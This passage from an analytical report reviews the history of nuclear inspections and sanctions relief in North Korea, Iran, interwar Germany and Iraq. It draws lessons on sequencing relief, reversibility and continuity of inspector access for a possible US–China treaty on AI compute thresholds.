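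The six governments met in December and failed to agree. China had tried to find a compromise by drafting phrases such as "scientific verification procedures", which did not mention samples. The United States wanted to stop the oil shipments, but it had already delivered its own 200,000 tons, and Russia and China continued their deliveries. North Korea had completed eight of the eleven disablement steps and received about 60 per cent of the aid, so neither side was far ahead on those items. But the United States had taken North Korea off its terrorism list in exchange for a promise that it could not prove. It could legally restore the listing but did not until November 2017.

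In April 2009 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch. North Korea quit the talks and expelled the inspectors in response, then tested a second nuclear weapon in May. Requiring a written promise of sampling might not have prevented this, but it would have forced North Korea to accept or reject sampling while the United States still had the delisting to offer.

### How the Iran deal ordered its steps

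The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal made the start of sanctions relief depend on a report from the IAEA. They had already tried trading small steps in an interim agreement of November 2013, under which Iran received $4.2 billion of its frozen money in instalments over six months while it limited its uranium enrichment. The final deal needed a larger exchange.

Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. It cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, sent more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its unfinished Arak reactor with concrete. Meanwhile, the United States and the European Union prepared legal orders to lift their nuclear sanctions once the IAEA confirmed Iran's steps. The IAEA confirmed them on 16 January 2016, and the relief began the same day.

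This sequence reduced the risk to both sides. Iran could see that the orders for relief were ready before it finished its part, and the governments granting relief did not themselves certify whether Iran had earned it. Some of Iran's steps were easier to reverse than others. Its surplus centrifuges stayed in the country under IAEA monitoring, but the uranium was in Russia and the reactor core was unusable.

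The negotiators also handled past nuclear work differently in the two deals. Before sanctions relief began, Iran had to cooperate with an IAEA inquiry into its earlier weapons research, though it did not have to satisfy the IAEA on every question. That inquiry ended in December 2015. North Korea received oil from the start of the Agreed Framework and was able to postpone the inquiry into its own past nuclear work for years.

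Snapback was meant to make this relief reversible. Under the deal, a government that believed Iran was seriously failing to comply could complain to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both then had another 15 days, after which the commission had five more days. If the complaint was still unresolved, the government could notify the UN Security Council.

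The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If it adopted none, the old UN sanctions returned. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but under this procedure a veto could only stop the relief from continuing. Any one of the United States, Britain or France could therefore bring the sanctions back.

Without extensions, the whole process took 65 days. The deal was designed to keep Iran's breakout time (the time needed to produce enough weapons material for one bomb) at a year or more. If governments detected a violation promptly, they could therefore restore sanctions and still have about ten months to act.

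Snapback still had weaknesses. It did not recover money Iran had already received, and it protected contracts that companies had signed before sanctions returned. Iran announced that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so using snapback over a small violation would risk the entire deal. The protection was also one-sided. If relief failed to arrive, Iran could complain to the same commission, but its main remedy was to stop keeping its own promises. It faced that choice after the United States left the deal in 2018. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in 2025, shortly before their power to do so expired.

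### What could serve as relief in a compute agreement

A snapback as slow as the Iran deal's would be too slow for a low compute threshold. During a 65-day delay, 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 22 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, the same chips could complete only about 2 per cent of a forbidden run in that time. The speed at which a government can withdraw relief therefore matters as much as the amount it offers. The United States and China could offer each other at least the following.

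| Relief | How quickly the giver can stop it | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | New deliveries at once, delivered chips not at all | Chips that work for years |
| Cloud access | Within minutes | Any models and results already downloaded |
| Reciprocal inspection | Before the next visit | Everything its inspectors have learned |

Chip sales are an awkward reward because they add to the capacity that the treaty is supposed to limit. The seller could deliver the chips in instalments and inspect each batch before sending the next. Suppose the United States promised China 100,000 H100-equivalents in ten batches, and China refused inspectors after the third. The 30,000 chips already delivered could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day but would need more than two and a half years to reach 10²⁷. Instalments could therefore work if the treaty's threshold were around 10²⁷ FLOP, but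 even the first batch would be too large if it were around 10²⁴. Chips that stop working without a regularly renewed licence would be easier to take back, if engineers could make them secure enough.

Cloud access, meaning the rental of chips that stay in the provider's data centre, is much easier to withdraw. The United States could offer to raise its new November 2026 limit on renting computing power abroad to Chinese companies, in stages as inspections proceeded. The provider would know how many chips each customer was using, which would also help with monitoring.

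But relief that one side can switch off in minutes is worth less to the other. A Chinese developer that relied on it would have to trust a foreign provider with its work and could lose access in an unrelated dispute. Beijing would probably prefer chips for the same reason North Korea wanted reactors as well as oil.

Under reciprocal inspection, the two sides don't have to negotiate what to give in return for a visit, because each admits the other's inspectors in exchange. Inspections can also be introduced easily in steps. The two governments could begin with one ordinary commercial data centre each, then add larger sites, and either could stop if the other did. Their most advanced laboratories and military data centres would probably come last. A single visit to one of those might reveal more than all the earlier visits together, and neither side could take that information back if the other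 then refused further inspections.

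## When inspectors are refused at the site: Germany in the 1920s and Iraq, 1991 to 2003

North Korea and Iran could bargain over when inspectors came in, but Germany in 1919 and Iraq in 1991 had just lost wars, and the victors gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. Both governments still kept inspectors out of particular buildings. The inspectors then had to rely on the victors to enforce access, and the victors often disagreed about how forcefully to do so.

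### Germany, 1920 to 1927

The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft and poison gas. The Allies set up the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission to enforce these terms, and it began work in January 1920 under a French general, Charles Nollet. Its officers could visit any place in Germany, and the German government had to hand over surplus weapons and supply documents. The commission supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles.

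The commission had more trouble with what Germany did not hand over. Its officers usually arranged visits through German liaison officers, who could warn staff at the site. German officials withheld records of recruitment and arms production, and hostile crowds sometimes attacked inspectors. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in January 1923, Germany stopped cooperating, and the commission could do little for about a year. By 1925 the German army was secretly training pilots in the Soviet Union, where the commission had no right to go.

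The Allies did have a reward to offer, since under the treaty their troops would leave the zone around Cologne in January 1925 if Germany had kept its obligations. The commission's interim findings showed that Germany had not, so the troops stayed, and in June the Allies sent Germany a list of what it still had to do. Germany had done only part of it by October, when it accepted its western borders in a wider settlement at Locarno. Allied troops began leaving Cologne on 1 December and had gone by the end of January 1926.

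The commission left a year later, with disputes over Germany's eastern fortresses and its exports of military goods still unresolved. The League of Nations inherited a right to investigate Germany but never used it. The prospect of evacuation had given Germany a reason to comply. But by late 1925 the Allies, especially Britain, wanted reconciliation more than complete disarmament, and they went ahead with the evacuation before Germany had fully complied.

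### What Iraq had to do, and what it would get

The UN Security Council set the terms for Iraq in Resolution 687 of April 1991, after the Gulf War. According to the UN's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq had 15 days to declare its weapons of mass destruction and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It then had to let inspectors destroy or remove them and monitor its industry. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with everything else, at first under the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus. UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to enter any site without notice, copy relevant records and take samples out of the country.

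In return, paragraph 22 of the resolution promised to end the embargo on Iraqi oil once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament, as Ekéus explained in a briefing (UN, 1996). Any permanent member could therefore keep the embargo in place with a veto. (Under snapback in the Iran deal, a permanent member could use its veto to bring sanctions back.) The resolution also did not specify how much evidence of disarmament would be enough.

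Iraq had reason to doubt that it would ever get this relief. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, argued that sanctions would probably last until someone replaced Saddam Hussein. In December 1998 the news agency IPS (1998) still thought the United States would probably veto lifting sanctions, even though the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, now favoured this if Iraq disarmed.

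The UN later replaced UNSCOM with the Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* criticises the original mandate as too vague. The mandate let inspectors go anywhere at any time but also required them to respect Iraq's sovereignty, so each side could cite the part that supported its position. Many officials had expected the work to take no more than about a year. UNSCOM started without an approved budget and depended on member states to lend it staff and equipment.

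Iraq created the most lasting problem itself in the summer of 1991, when it secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had not declared, along with records that could have proved what it had destroyed. It later acknowledged that it had decided that year to limit its disclosures so that it could keep some weapons. In March 1992 it admitted to 89 undeclared missiles and more chemical weapons, most of which it said no longer existed. Inspectors dug up fragments but could not always tell how many weapons they came from. The rule on broken chips in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent this problem.

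### Trucks, a car park and a ministry

In late June 1991 Iraqi guards stopped nuclear inspectors at the gate of a military site. According to an inspector's account in Dawn, the team could see Iraqis loading equipment onto trucks and driving out the back. The trucks carried calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with large magnets. When the inspectors chased the trucks, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. The UN Security Council condemned the refusal and sent a high-level mission to Baghdad, and Iraq promised inspectors immediate access and the right to stop moving vehicles. Aircraft and satellites had tracked the convoy, and inspectors later seized the equipment and had it destroyed.

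In September inspectors found a large set of documents about Iraq's efforts to build a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials confiscated some of them. When the inspectors refused to give up a second set, the officials would not let them leave with it, objecting in particular to the loss of personnel records. The team spent four days in the car park. The Council declared that UNSCOM alone could decide which documents were relevant, and its president threatened enforcement by member states. Iraq then let the team leave with the papers. The delay did little harm to the inspection because the inspectors were already holding the evidence.

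Inspectors were in a much weaker position at the Ministry of Agriculture in July 1992. UNSCOM had reliable information that the building contained weapons archives, but Iraq argued that a civilian ministry was outside the inspectors' mandate. Inspectors watched the building from outside for 17 days, then left because they were no longer safe. The Council called the refusal a "material and unacceptable breach" but did not back this up with force. On about 29 July, after more than three weeks, Iraq admitted a team that included no nationals of the countries that had fought it in 1991. The team found no archives. According to the UN's chronology, evidence from the building was consistent with somebody having removed items during the standoff.

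Iraq had therefore gained a say in who could inspect it, and it had probably gained enough time to empty the building. Other disputes in the 1990s went similarly.

| Date | What Iraq refused | Length | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | UNSCOM's use of its own aircraft | At least 11 days | Council declared a material breach; the United States, Britain and France bombed southern Iraq | Flights resumed |
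| June to July 1993 | Cameras at two missile test stands | Several weeks | Council warned of serious consequences | Iraq accepted the cameras |
| March 1996 | Immediate entry to five sites | Up to 17 hours | Council called it a clear violation | Inspectors entered late |
| November 1996 to February 1997 | Removal of missile engine remnants for analysis | About three months | Council deplored the refusal | Iraq released the remnants |
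| June 1997 | Entry to certain sites, after interference with helicopters | Varied by site | Council suspended its regular sanctions reviews | New refusals in September |

Only the first of these led to bombing, although Iraq was also challenging Western air patrols at the time. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that the Council responded to Iraq's challenges with "diminishing vigor". The penalty of June 1997 was especially weak, since suspending the reviews did Iraq little harm if it expected an American veto anyway.

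How much a delay matters depends on what the inspectors are looking for. Missile engines were still useful evidence after a three-month delay, but a 17-hour delay was long enough to remove a room full of papers. It would take 100,000 H100s less than half of those 17 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

### The biological programme

Until 1995 Iraq said it had done only defensive research on biological weapons. UNSCOM disproved this mainly with trade records. Its inspectors traced imports of growth medium, a nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals used about 200 kilograms a year, but in 1988 the country imported 39 tonnes, almost 200 times as much. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive programme but still denied putting the agents into weapons.

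The same month, Iraq threatened to end cooperation unless the Council made progress on lifting sanctions by 31 August. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq withdrew its deadline, probably because it expected him to talk. It admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents and gave inspectors a large collection of documents that it said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm. In 1996 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al-Hakam, the main plant for producing biological agents, which Iraq had presented as an animal-feed factory.

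UNSCOM admitted in its final disarmament report that Iraq had substantially misled it for four years. The report, which Türk and van Walsum circulated in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), says that inspectors had to revise favourable conclusions based largely on Iraq's own declarations, and then sought documents or physical evidence for every claim. UNMOVIC describes this as making Iraq try to prove a negative, and considers that "mission impossible" in many cases.

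Iraq's statements about the nerve agent VX show why it could not easily recover its credibility. In 1991 Iraq declared only laboratory research on VX. After UNSCOM found evidence of a much larger programme, Iraq admitted in 1996 to having made 3.9 tonnes, according to the UN's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005). It said it had secretly destroyed all of the VX in 1991. The claim may well have been true, but Iraq could not prove it, and inspectors had already caught the government lying about VX.

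### Rules for sensitive sites

UNSCOM then began investigating who in Iraq was hiding the evidence. This led its teams to sites of the Republican Guard and the security services, which also protected Saddam. In June 1996 Iraq refused them entry to several of these sites, citing national security. The Council condemned the refusals on 12 June, and Iraq turned away another team the next day. The United States failed to win support in the Council for military action, so the Council sent Ekéus to negotiate.

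On 22 June Ekéus and Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, agreed on a programme of work and talks every two months. Ekéus also issued special rules for sites that Iraq declared sensitive. Iraq had to freeze movement inside these sites, and only four inspectors could enter. Ekéus later told the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation into the 2003 war, that the rules guaranteed inspections but implied some delay. The Washington Institute reports that the United States and other allies considered the rules a concession to Baghdad.

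The rules did not work well. In July 1996 Iraq blocked inspectors at a Republican Guard site at Baghdad's airport, and they found nothing when they got in a few days later. Iraq blamed that summer's problems on "confusion and misunderstandings", according to the UN (1996) report on talks in August. A misunderstanding would not easily explain what happened on 17 September 1997, when inspectors waiting to enter a sensitive site filmed people moving files, burning documents and dumping ash into a river.

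The chief inspector could not stop the burning because he was outside. The UN's *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997) records that Iraq agreed that December to let the chief inspector and an Iraqi escort enter as soon as it declared a site sensitive, to make sure nobody destroyed anything. Iraq also accepted larger teams and promised shorter delays, but it still would not admit anyone to the most secret rooms.

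### American inspectors and presidential sites

In September and October 1997, Iraq kept inspectors out of three sites that it called presidential, a category that the 1996 rules did not include. On 23 October the UN Security Council threatened to restrict the travel of Iraqi officials, but France, Russia, China, Egypt and Kenya abstained.

Six days later Iraq announced that it would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM, and demanded that UNSCOM stop using an American U-2 spy plane. The Council imposed the travel restrictions on 12 November, and the next day Iraq expelled the American inspectors. UNSCOM's new head, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, withdrew most of the others. Russia negotiated their return, and inspections resumed on 22 November with the Americans included.

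The inspectors had been away for nine days, which broke their continuity of knowledge about the monitored sites. During the dispute Iraq had moved equipment with both civilian and weapons uses out of those sites. By mid-December UNSCOM had confirmed that the equipment was back at every site it had visited. It had found no evidence of misuse except one possible case, which it was still investigating.

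Butler went to Baghdad that month to discuss the presidential sites. Aziz told him that inspectors could neither enter nor fly over them, even under special arrangements. When Butler asked for a map, Aziz replied that it would help the United States bomb the sites. He offered to provide one if the Council's president guaranteed in writing that no such bombing would ever happen. In January 1998 Iraq also stopped cooperating with one inspection team because it included too many Americans and Britons.

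As American and British forces prepared to attack, Annan flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum with Aziz on 23 February. The Acronym Institute's *Conflict Narrowly Averted in Iraq* judges that the memorandum almost certainly prevented military strikes. Iraq again promised immediate and unrestricted access everywhere, but inspections of eight presidential sites would follow special procedures, with senior diplomats accompanying the inspectors. The Council endorsed the memorandum and threatened Iraq with the severest consequences if it broke its promise.

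Inspectors completed their first visits to the eight sites on 4 April, about six months after the first refusals. They found many of the buildings almost empty, with no documents or computers. They could not tell whether Iraq had removed weapons records, ordinary government papers or both. The Council welcomed the improved access in May, and the travel restrictions ended.

Iraq did not get much closer to sanctions relief. The memorandum between the UN and Iraq said only that lifting sanctions was of "paramount importance" to Iraq, and that Annan would bring the matter to the Council's attention. He had no power to promise more. In an April report (UN, 1998), UNSCOM pointed out that access was only a means of finding and removing weapons. Between February and April, international experts concluded unanimously that Iraq had still not provided enough information about VX, missile warheads or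 biological weapons.

### How American intelligence used the inspections

Iraq often said the inspectors were spies, and it was partly right. UNSCOM needed intelligence from member states to do its work. The United States lent it the U-2 in 1991, and American analysts examined the pictures. With UNSCOM's permission, the American inspector Scott Ritter and some colleagues also took pictures to Israel for analysis. In 1996 UNSCOM began using eavesdropping devices in Iraq and sending the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States.

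The most serious allegations came out in early 1999. The Washington Post reported that CIA engineers, working as UN technicians, had installed equipment to spy on Iraqi sites without Butler's knowledge. Ritter alleged that some of this spying was used to target Saddam for bombing. Butler denied that intelligence agencies had "piggybacked" on UNSCOM and disputed parts of Ritter's account. Ekéus has said that he resisted attempts at such spying.

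There is fairly strong evidence that American intelligence exploited the inspections, but much less evidence that UNSCOM's leaders intended this. Searching for weapons was also hard to separate from spying on Saddam. The security services that hid weapons documents also protected him, so anyone who listened to their radios to find the documents would learn about his movements too.

Iraq's fear of bombing was also reasonable, since American and British aircraft and missiles attacked its security and Republican Guard buildings in December 1998. UNMOVIC accepts that Iraq's protests "at least superficially" reflected some legitimate concerns. But Iraq began hiding weapons in April 1991, before the U-2 flights started and years before the eavesdropping, so spying cannot explain why the concealment began. The spying did give Iraq a better argument for continuing it, and gave sympathetic governments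 a reason to listen.

UNMOVIC later tried to avoid the problem by employing most of its inspectors as UN staff, instead of borrowing them from governments. It still needed intelligence from governments to decide where to look.

### The halt in cooperation and the December bombing

In July 1998 inspectors at Iraq's air force headquarters found a document about the chemical bombs Iraq had used in the 1980s. It listed about 6,000 fewer bombs than Iraq had declared using, so those 6,000 might still exist. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and refused to return it.

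On 3 August Aziz demanded that Butler certify Iraq as free of banned weapons, and Butler said he could not. Two days later Iraq stopped all disarmament inspections and restricted UNSCOM's monitoring, and on 31 October it halted the monitoring too. The Council suspended its sanctions reviews again but offered Iraq a comprehensive review of its disarmament if it resumed full cooperation. Iraq agreed on 14 November, with American strikes imminent, after more than three months without disarmament inspections.

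The inspectors had a month to test Iraq's promise, and their two agencies disagreed about the results. Annan sent both reports to the Council in *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998). The IAEA, which had few nuclear questions left to resolve, carried out 28 inspections at known sites and 11 at new ones, and reported that Iraq had provided the necessary cooperation. Butler reported that Iraq had not cooperated fully with UNSCOM. UNSCOM had asked for 12 sets of documents and received 64 pages in response to one request. Iraq had emptied some buildings before inspectors arrived, refused to let a team photograph bombs, and kept inspectors out of one monitored site because it was a Friday.

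The most prominent refusal was at an office of the ruling Ba'ath Party in Baghdad, where UNSCOM said it had solid evidence of banned material. Iraq insisted on the 1996 rules, although it had agreed to change them, and asked for a formal letter stating what the inspectors were looking for. Such a letter would have told Iraq what to remove. The inspectors left without satisfactory access, so they never learned whether their information was correct.

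Iraq replied that Butler had singled out five incidents in about 300 inspections, and Butler acknowledged that most monitoring visits had gone smoothly. But a low rate of obstruction is weak evidence of compliance, because a government with something to hide would obstruct only the few visits that might reveal it. Reuters' *UNSCOM Inspectors Resume Full-Scale Operations in Iraq* reports that diplomats in Baghdad nevertheless doubted whether some of the incidents were major infringements.

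Annan gave the Council three options: decide that there was no basis for a comprehensive review, allow Iraq more time, or hold the review anyway. The Council never chose one. Butler evacuated his staff, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing on 16 December while the Council was still discussing the reports. Russia accused Butler of distorting the situation to justify an attack, while the United States blamed Iraq's "unremitting defiance".

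Iraq then refused to let UNSCOM return, according to IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999), so the bombing ended the inspections it was supposed to enforce.

### Four years without inspectors, and the return

The Council took a year to agree on a replacement. In December 1999 it created UNMOVIC and offered Iraq easier terms. If Iraq cooperated and made progress on its remaining obligations, the Council would suspend sanctions, though not end them, as the Washington Institute explains. Three permanent members, Russia, France and China, abstained, and Iraq rejected the offer. Iraq had little reason to hurry, because those three had not supported the terms and it could now sell oil through a UN programme to pay for food and other essential goods.

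UN weapons inspectors did not visit suspected sites in Iraq again until 27 November 2002. By then the United States was threatening to invade, and the UN Security Council had voted unanimously for Resolution 1441. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the resolution gave UNMOVIC, the UN inspection body, unrestricted access to every site and to private interviews. Iraq promptly opened even its presidential sites. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first two months, although Iraqi scientists were reluctant to talk without a government witness.

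UNMOVIC, led by the former IAEA head Hans Blix, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but it found a few empty chemical warheads and a new missile, the Al-Samoud 2, that exceeded the 150-kilometre limit. In March 2003 it supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles, most of those Iraq had. Blix told the Council that resolving the remaining questions would take months.

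The United States and Britain were unwilling to wait. On 5 February the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, had shown the Council satellite images of trucks at a suspected chemical weapons site. According to the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, he presented them as decontamination vehicles that proved Iraq had chemical weapons and was deceiving inspectors. Blix replied nine days later that the activity could just as easily have been routine. The inspectors withdrew in mid-March, and the invasion began on 20 March.

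Iraq's admission of inspectors in 2002 is good evidence that a united Security Council and a credible threat can end a refusal quickly. But Iraq had little to gain from complying if the United States intended to remove its government anyway. The military deployment that got the inspectors in also left them very little time, because troops could not wait in the desert indefinitely.

### No stockpiles

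After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, more than a thousand specialists and support staff, to look for weapons. They could search any building, read captured archives and question prisoners. Their main report, published in 2004 under Charles Duelfer, Butler's former deputy, concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when the war began. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and had abandoned its biological weapons programme by about 1996. The group found only small numbers of old chemical munitions.

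The inspections had therefore achieved more than most governments realised. UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of chemical weapons, missiles and production plants, and had exposed the biological weapons programme. UNMOVIC argues that monitoring also stopped secret missile projects that Iraq had continued in 1992 and 1993, and that Iraq resumed banned missile work only when inspectors were absent between 1999 and 2002. UNMOVIC had an interest in showing that inspections worked, but the Iraq Survey Group's findings largely support its conclusion.

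Governments had gone wrong by treating gaps in the accounting as evidence of weapons. UNSCOM's final report listed items it could not account for, including 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas, which Iraq said it had lost. These were a reasonable concern, because a dozen similar shells found in 1997 and 1998 still contained mustard gas at least 94 per cent pure. But UNSCOM calculated many of its balances from Iraq's own unreliable declarations, so a gap could mean hidden weapons, secret destruction or bad bookkeeping. By 2003 American and British leaders were presenting such gaps as weapons Iraq still had.

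Inspectors sometimes inferred too much from obstruction as well. The Iraq Inquiry's chapter *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* quotes UNSCOM's view in 1997 that full access would be "highly likely" to reveal banned items, and that Iraq's obstruction supported this conclusion. UNSCOM's experience before 1995 made that a reasonable guess. Iraq may still have been hiding documents, but later searches found no sign that it was hiding weapons stockpiles.

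Iraq probably kept obstructing for several reasons. At first it was hiding weapons. After secretly destroying them, it had to hide the original deception. Aziz told Butler in 1997 that the government had decided in 1991 to "obliterate" all traces of its biological programme, citing national security and survival. Saddam also feared assassination, so he had good reason to keep foreigners away from his guards and palaces. Iraqi officials often complained that whatever they did, inspectors would ask for more and sanctions would remain.

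Saddam gave another explanation to an FBI interrogator in 2004, saying he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond to his refusal to readmit inspectors. The Iraq Survey Group also thought that he wanted to keep Iran uncertain about Iraq's weapons, and that he hoped to rebuild some weapons programmes once sanctions ended, though it found no formal plan. This evidence comes largely from prisoners explaining a war they had lost. It is also hard to reconcile with Iraq's public statements, since Aziz had insisted to Butler that Iraq had "not one gram" of biological agents. If Saddam was trying to persuade Iran that he might still have weapons and the Council that he had none, every refused inspection helped him with Iran but hurt his case with the Council.

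## When access stops while talks go on: Iran, 2018 to 2026

The IAEA had measured almost all of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, whereas inspectors in Iraq were looking for weapons that nobody had counted. The agency lost track of the uranium only when its visits stopped in June 2025. Iran had been reducing access in stages since 2021, while diplomats hoped that a wider deal would later make up for the lost access, but no such deal had been reached by December 2026.

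### How inspectors carry a measurement forward

For nuclear material, continuity of knowledge starts with a measurement. An inspector weighs a cylinder of uranium, measures its enrichment and closes it with a numbered seal. If she finds the same seal intact on her next visit, the old measurement still holds. Cameras cover places where seals are impractical, such as a hall in which staff move cylinders. They take pictures often enough that nobody could remove a cylinder between two frames.

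A working plant also makes and uses up material, so inspectors keep a running account:

*stock now = last verified stock + production since then − removals since then*

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the best-known figure in the Iranian dispute, an estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. For the other 8 kilograms, the IAEA relied on information from Iran and the plants' past operating records. The uncertainty was small, because those 8 kilograms contained at most 4.8 kilograms of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity.

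If inspectors miss a few weeks, they may be able to check the seals and resume their accounting. If somebody has broken the seals or moved the cylinders, inspectors have to measure the whole stock again and work out from records what the plant did in the meantime. They can measure only what the host shows them. If the new total is too low, the host may say it used or lost the rest, and inspectors have the same problem as in Iraq.

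After a gap in monitoring, equipment can be harder to account for than nuclear material. An unmonitored workshop may have made any number of centrifuges up to its capacity, and a count at the declared plants will miss any installed elsewhere.

Maintaining a continuous monitoring record is cheap by comparison. The IAEA (2025) put the yearly cost of applying Iran's Additional Protocol and monitoring the 2015 deal at €10.4 million, roughly the price of 400 Nvidia H100 chips.

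### Recordings that inspectors could not watch

President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then began exceeding them in steps. In December 2020 its parliament passed a law requiring the government to cut back inspections unless sanctions relief arrived soon.

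On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, so inspectors lost their short-notice visits to places outside the declared nuclear sites. They also lost access to the workshops where Iran made, assembled and tested centrifuges. Iran also stopped following a rule requiring it to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. An older version of the rule requires notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The IAEA maintains that Iran could not drop the newer version without the agency's agreement.

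Two days before the cut, Grossi had negotiated a stopgap in Tehran. Cameras would keep running for three months, but Iran would hold the recordings. Iran would give the recordings to the IAEA if the United States lifted its sanctions in that time, and erase them if it didn't. This suited both sides during the talks on reviving the 2015 deal, because the IAEA might still be able to fill the gap in its record later, and Iran didn't have to hand anything over before it got sanctions relief. But Iran had the only copy, so the IAEA's chance of filling the gap depended on Iran still wanting a deal.

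The arrangement formally expired in June 2021, after a one-month extension. In September Iran agreed to let inspectors service the cameras and replace their full memory cards. The cards would stay in Iran under joint seal, so nobody outside the country could see the pictures. The agreement led Western governments to drop a planned censure of Iran by the IAEA's Board, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*.

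The hidden recordings were also incomplete. In June 2021 an attack damaged cameras at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj, and Iran removed them. It did not let the IAEA install new ones until December, and inspectors never received all of the footage from before the attack. Workers could have made centrifuge parts there for months without being recorded.

In June 2022 the Board censured Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras. Grossi warned that within three or four weeks the IAEA would lose its chance to restore continuity. The talks to revive the deal broke down later that year, and the IAEA eventually concluded that it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium there.

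### The June 2025 strikes

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, mainly because of the undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. Inspectors planned to go on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, two days before a scheduled round of talks between Iran and the United States. American aircraft struck three nuclear sites on 22 June.

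Iran did not refuse access at first. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 3 September, explains that the agency halted its work for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors. But on the first day of the bombing, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded site. Iran has never reported what it moved, if anything.

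On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until the country's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's reasons were safety and the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks. The law allowed the halt in access, which had begun because of the bombing, to continue after the bombing ended.

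The IAEA pointed out on 30 July that an inspection of the highly enriched uranium was already overdue under its one-month detection goal. In August Iran proposed a new arrangement, under which the IAEA would request each visit to an undamaged site separately. For the bombed sites, which mattered most, Iran would send a report within a month of finalising the arrangement, and the two sides would then negotiate how to cooperate. Inspectors would therefore have needed a second agreement before they could enter those sites.

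Iran also objected to two experienced inspectors. After a visit in May, they had taken some pages describing the inside of the Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna, when the pages should have stayed at the plant. The IAEA regretted the mistake and returned the pages, which it said contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. A month after that visit, the United States bombed Fordow. The IAEA's account does not connect the pages with the bombing, but the timing helps explain why Iran took the mistake so seriously.

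### Snapback and the Cairo agreement

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Their power to do so would expire on 18 October, so they could not wait for a long negotiation. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran admitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

Twelve days later, Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how to restart inspections. According to a second IAEA report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 12 November, Iran promised to report on the bombed sites and their uranium "at the earliest possible time". Inspections of undamaged sites would resume with advance notice. The IAEA's summary of the terms includes no date for a visit to a bombed site.

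The three governments did not consider this enough, and the old UN sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran called snapback "null and void", and Russia and China also rejected it. The restored Security Council resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment. They also require the IAEA to verify the suspension, which added to the agency's work when it had much less access.

The threat of snapback probably helped produce the Cairo agreement, but snapback itself did not get inspectors into the bombed sites. It also did not immediately end visits to other sites. In September the IAEA had announced 11 inspections at undamaged sites in Tehran and Isfahan, and Iran allowed them at only one site, a research reactor. After a reminder in October, inspectors visited four sites in Tehran as well as Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station. On 11 November Iran told the IAEA that any cooperation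 depended on Iran's own security council.

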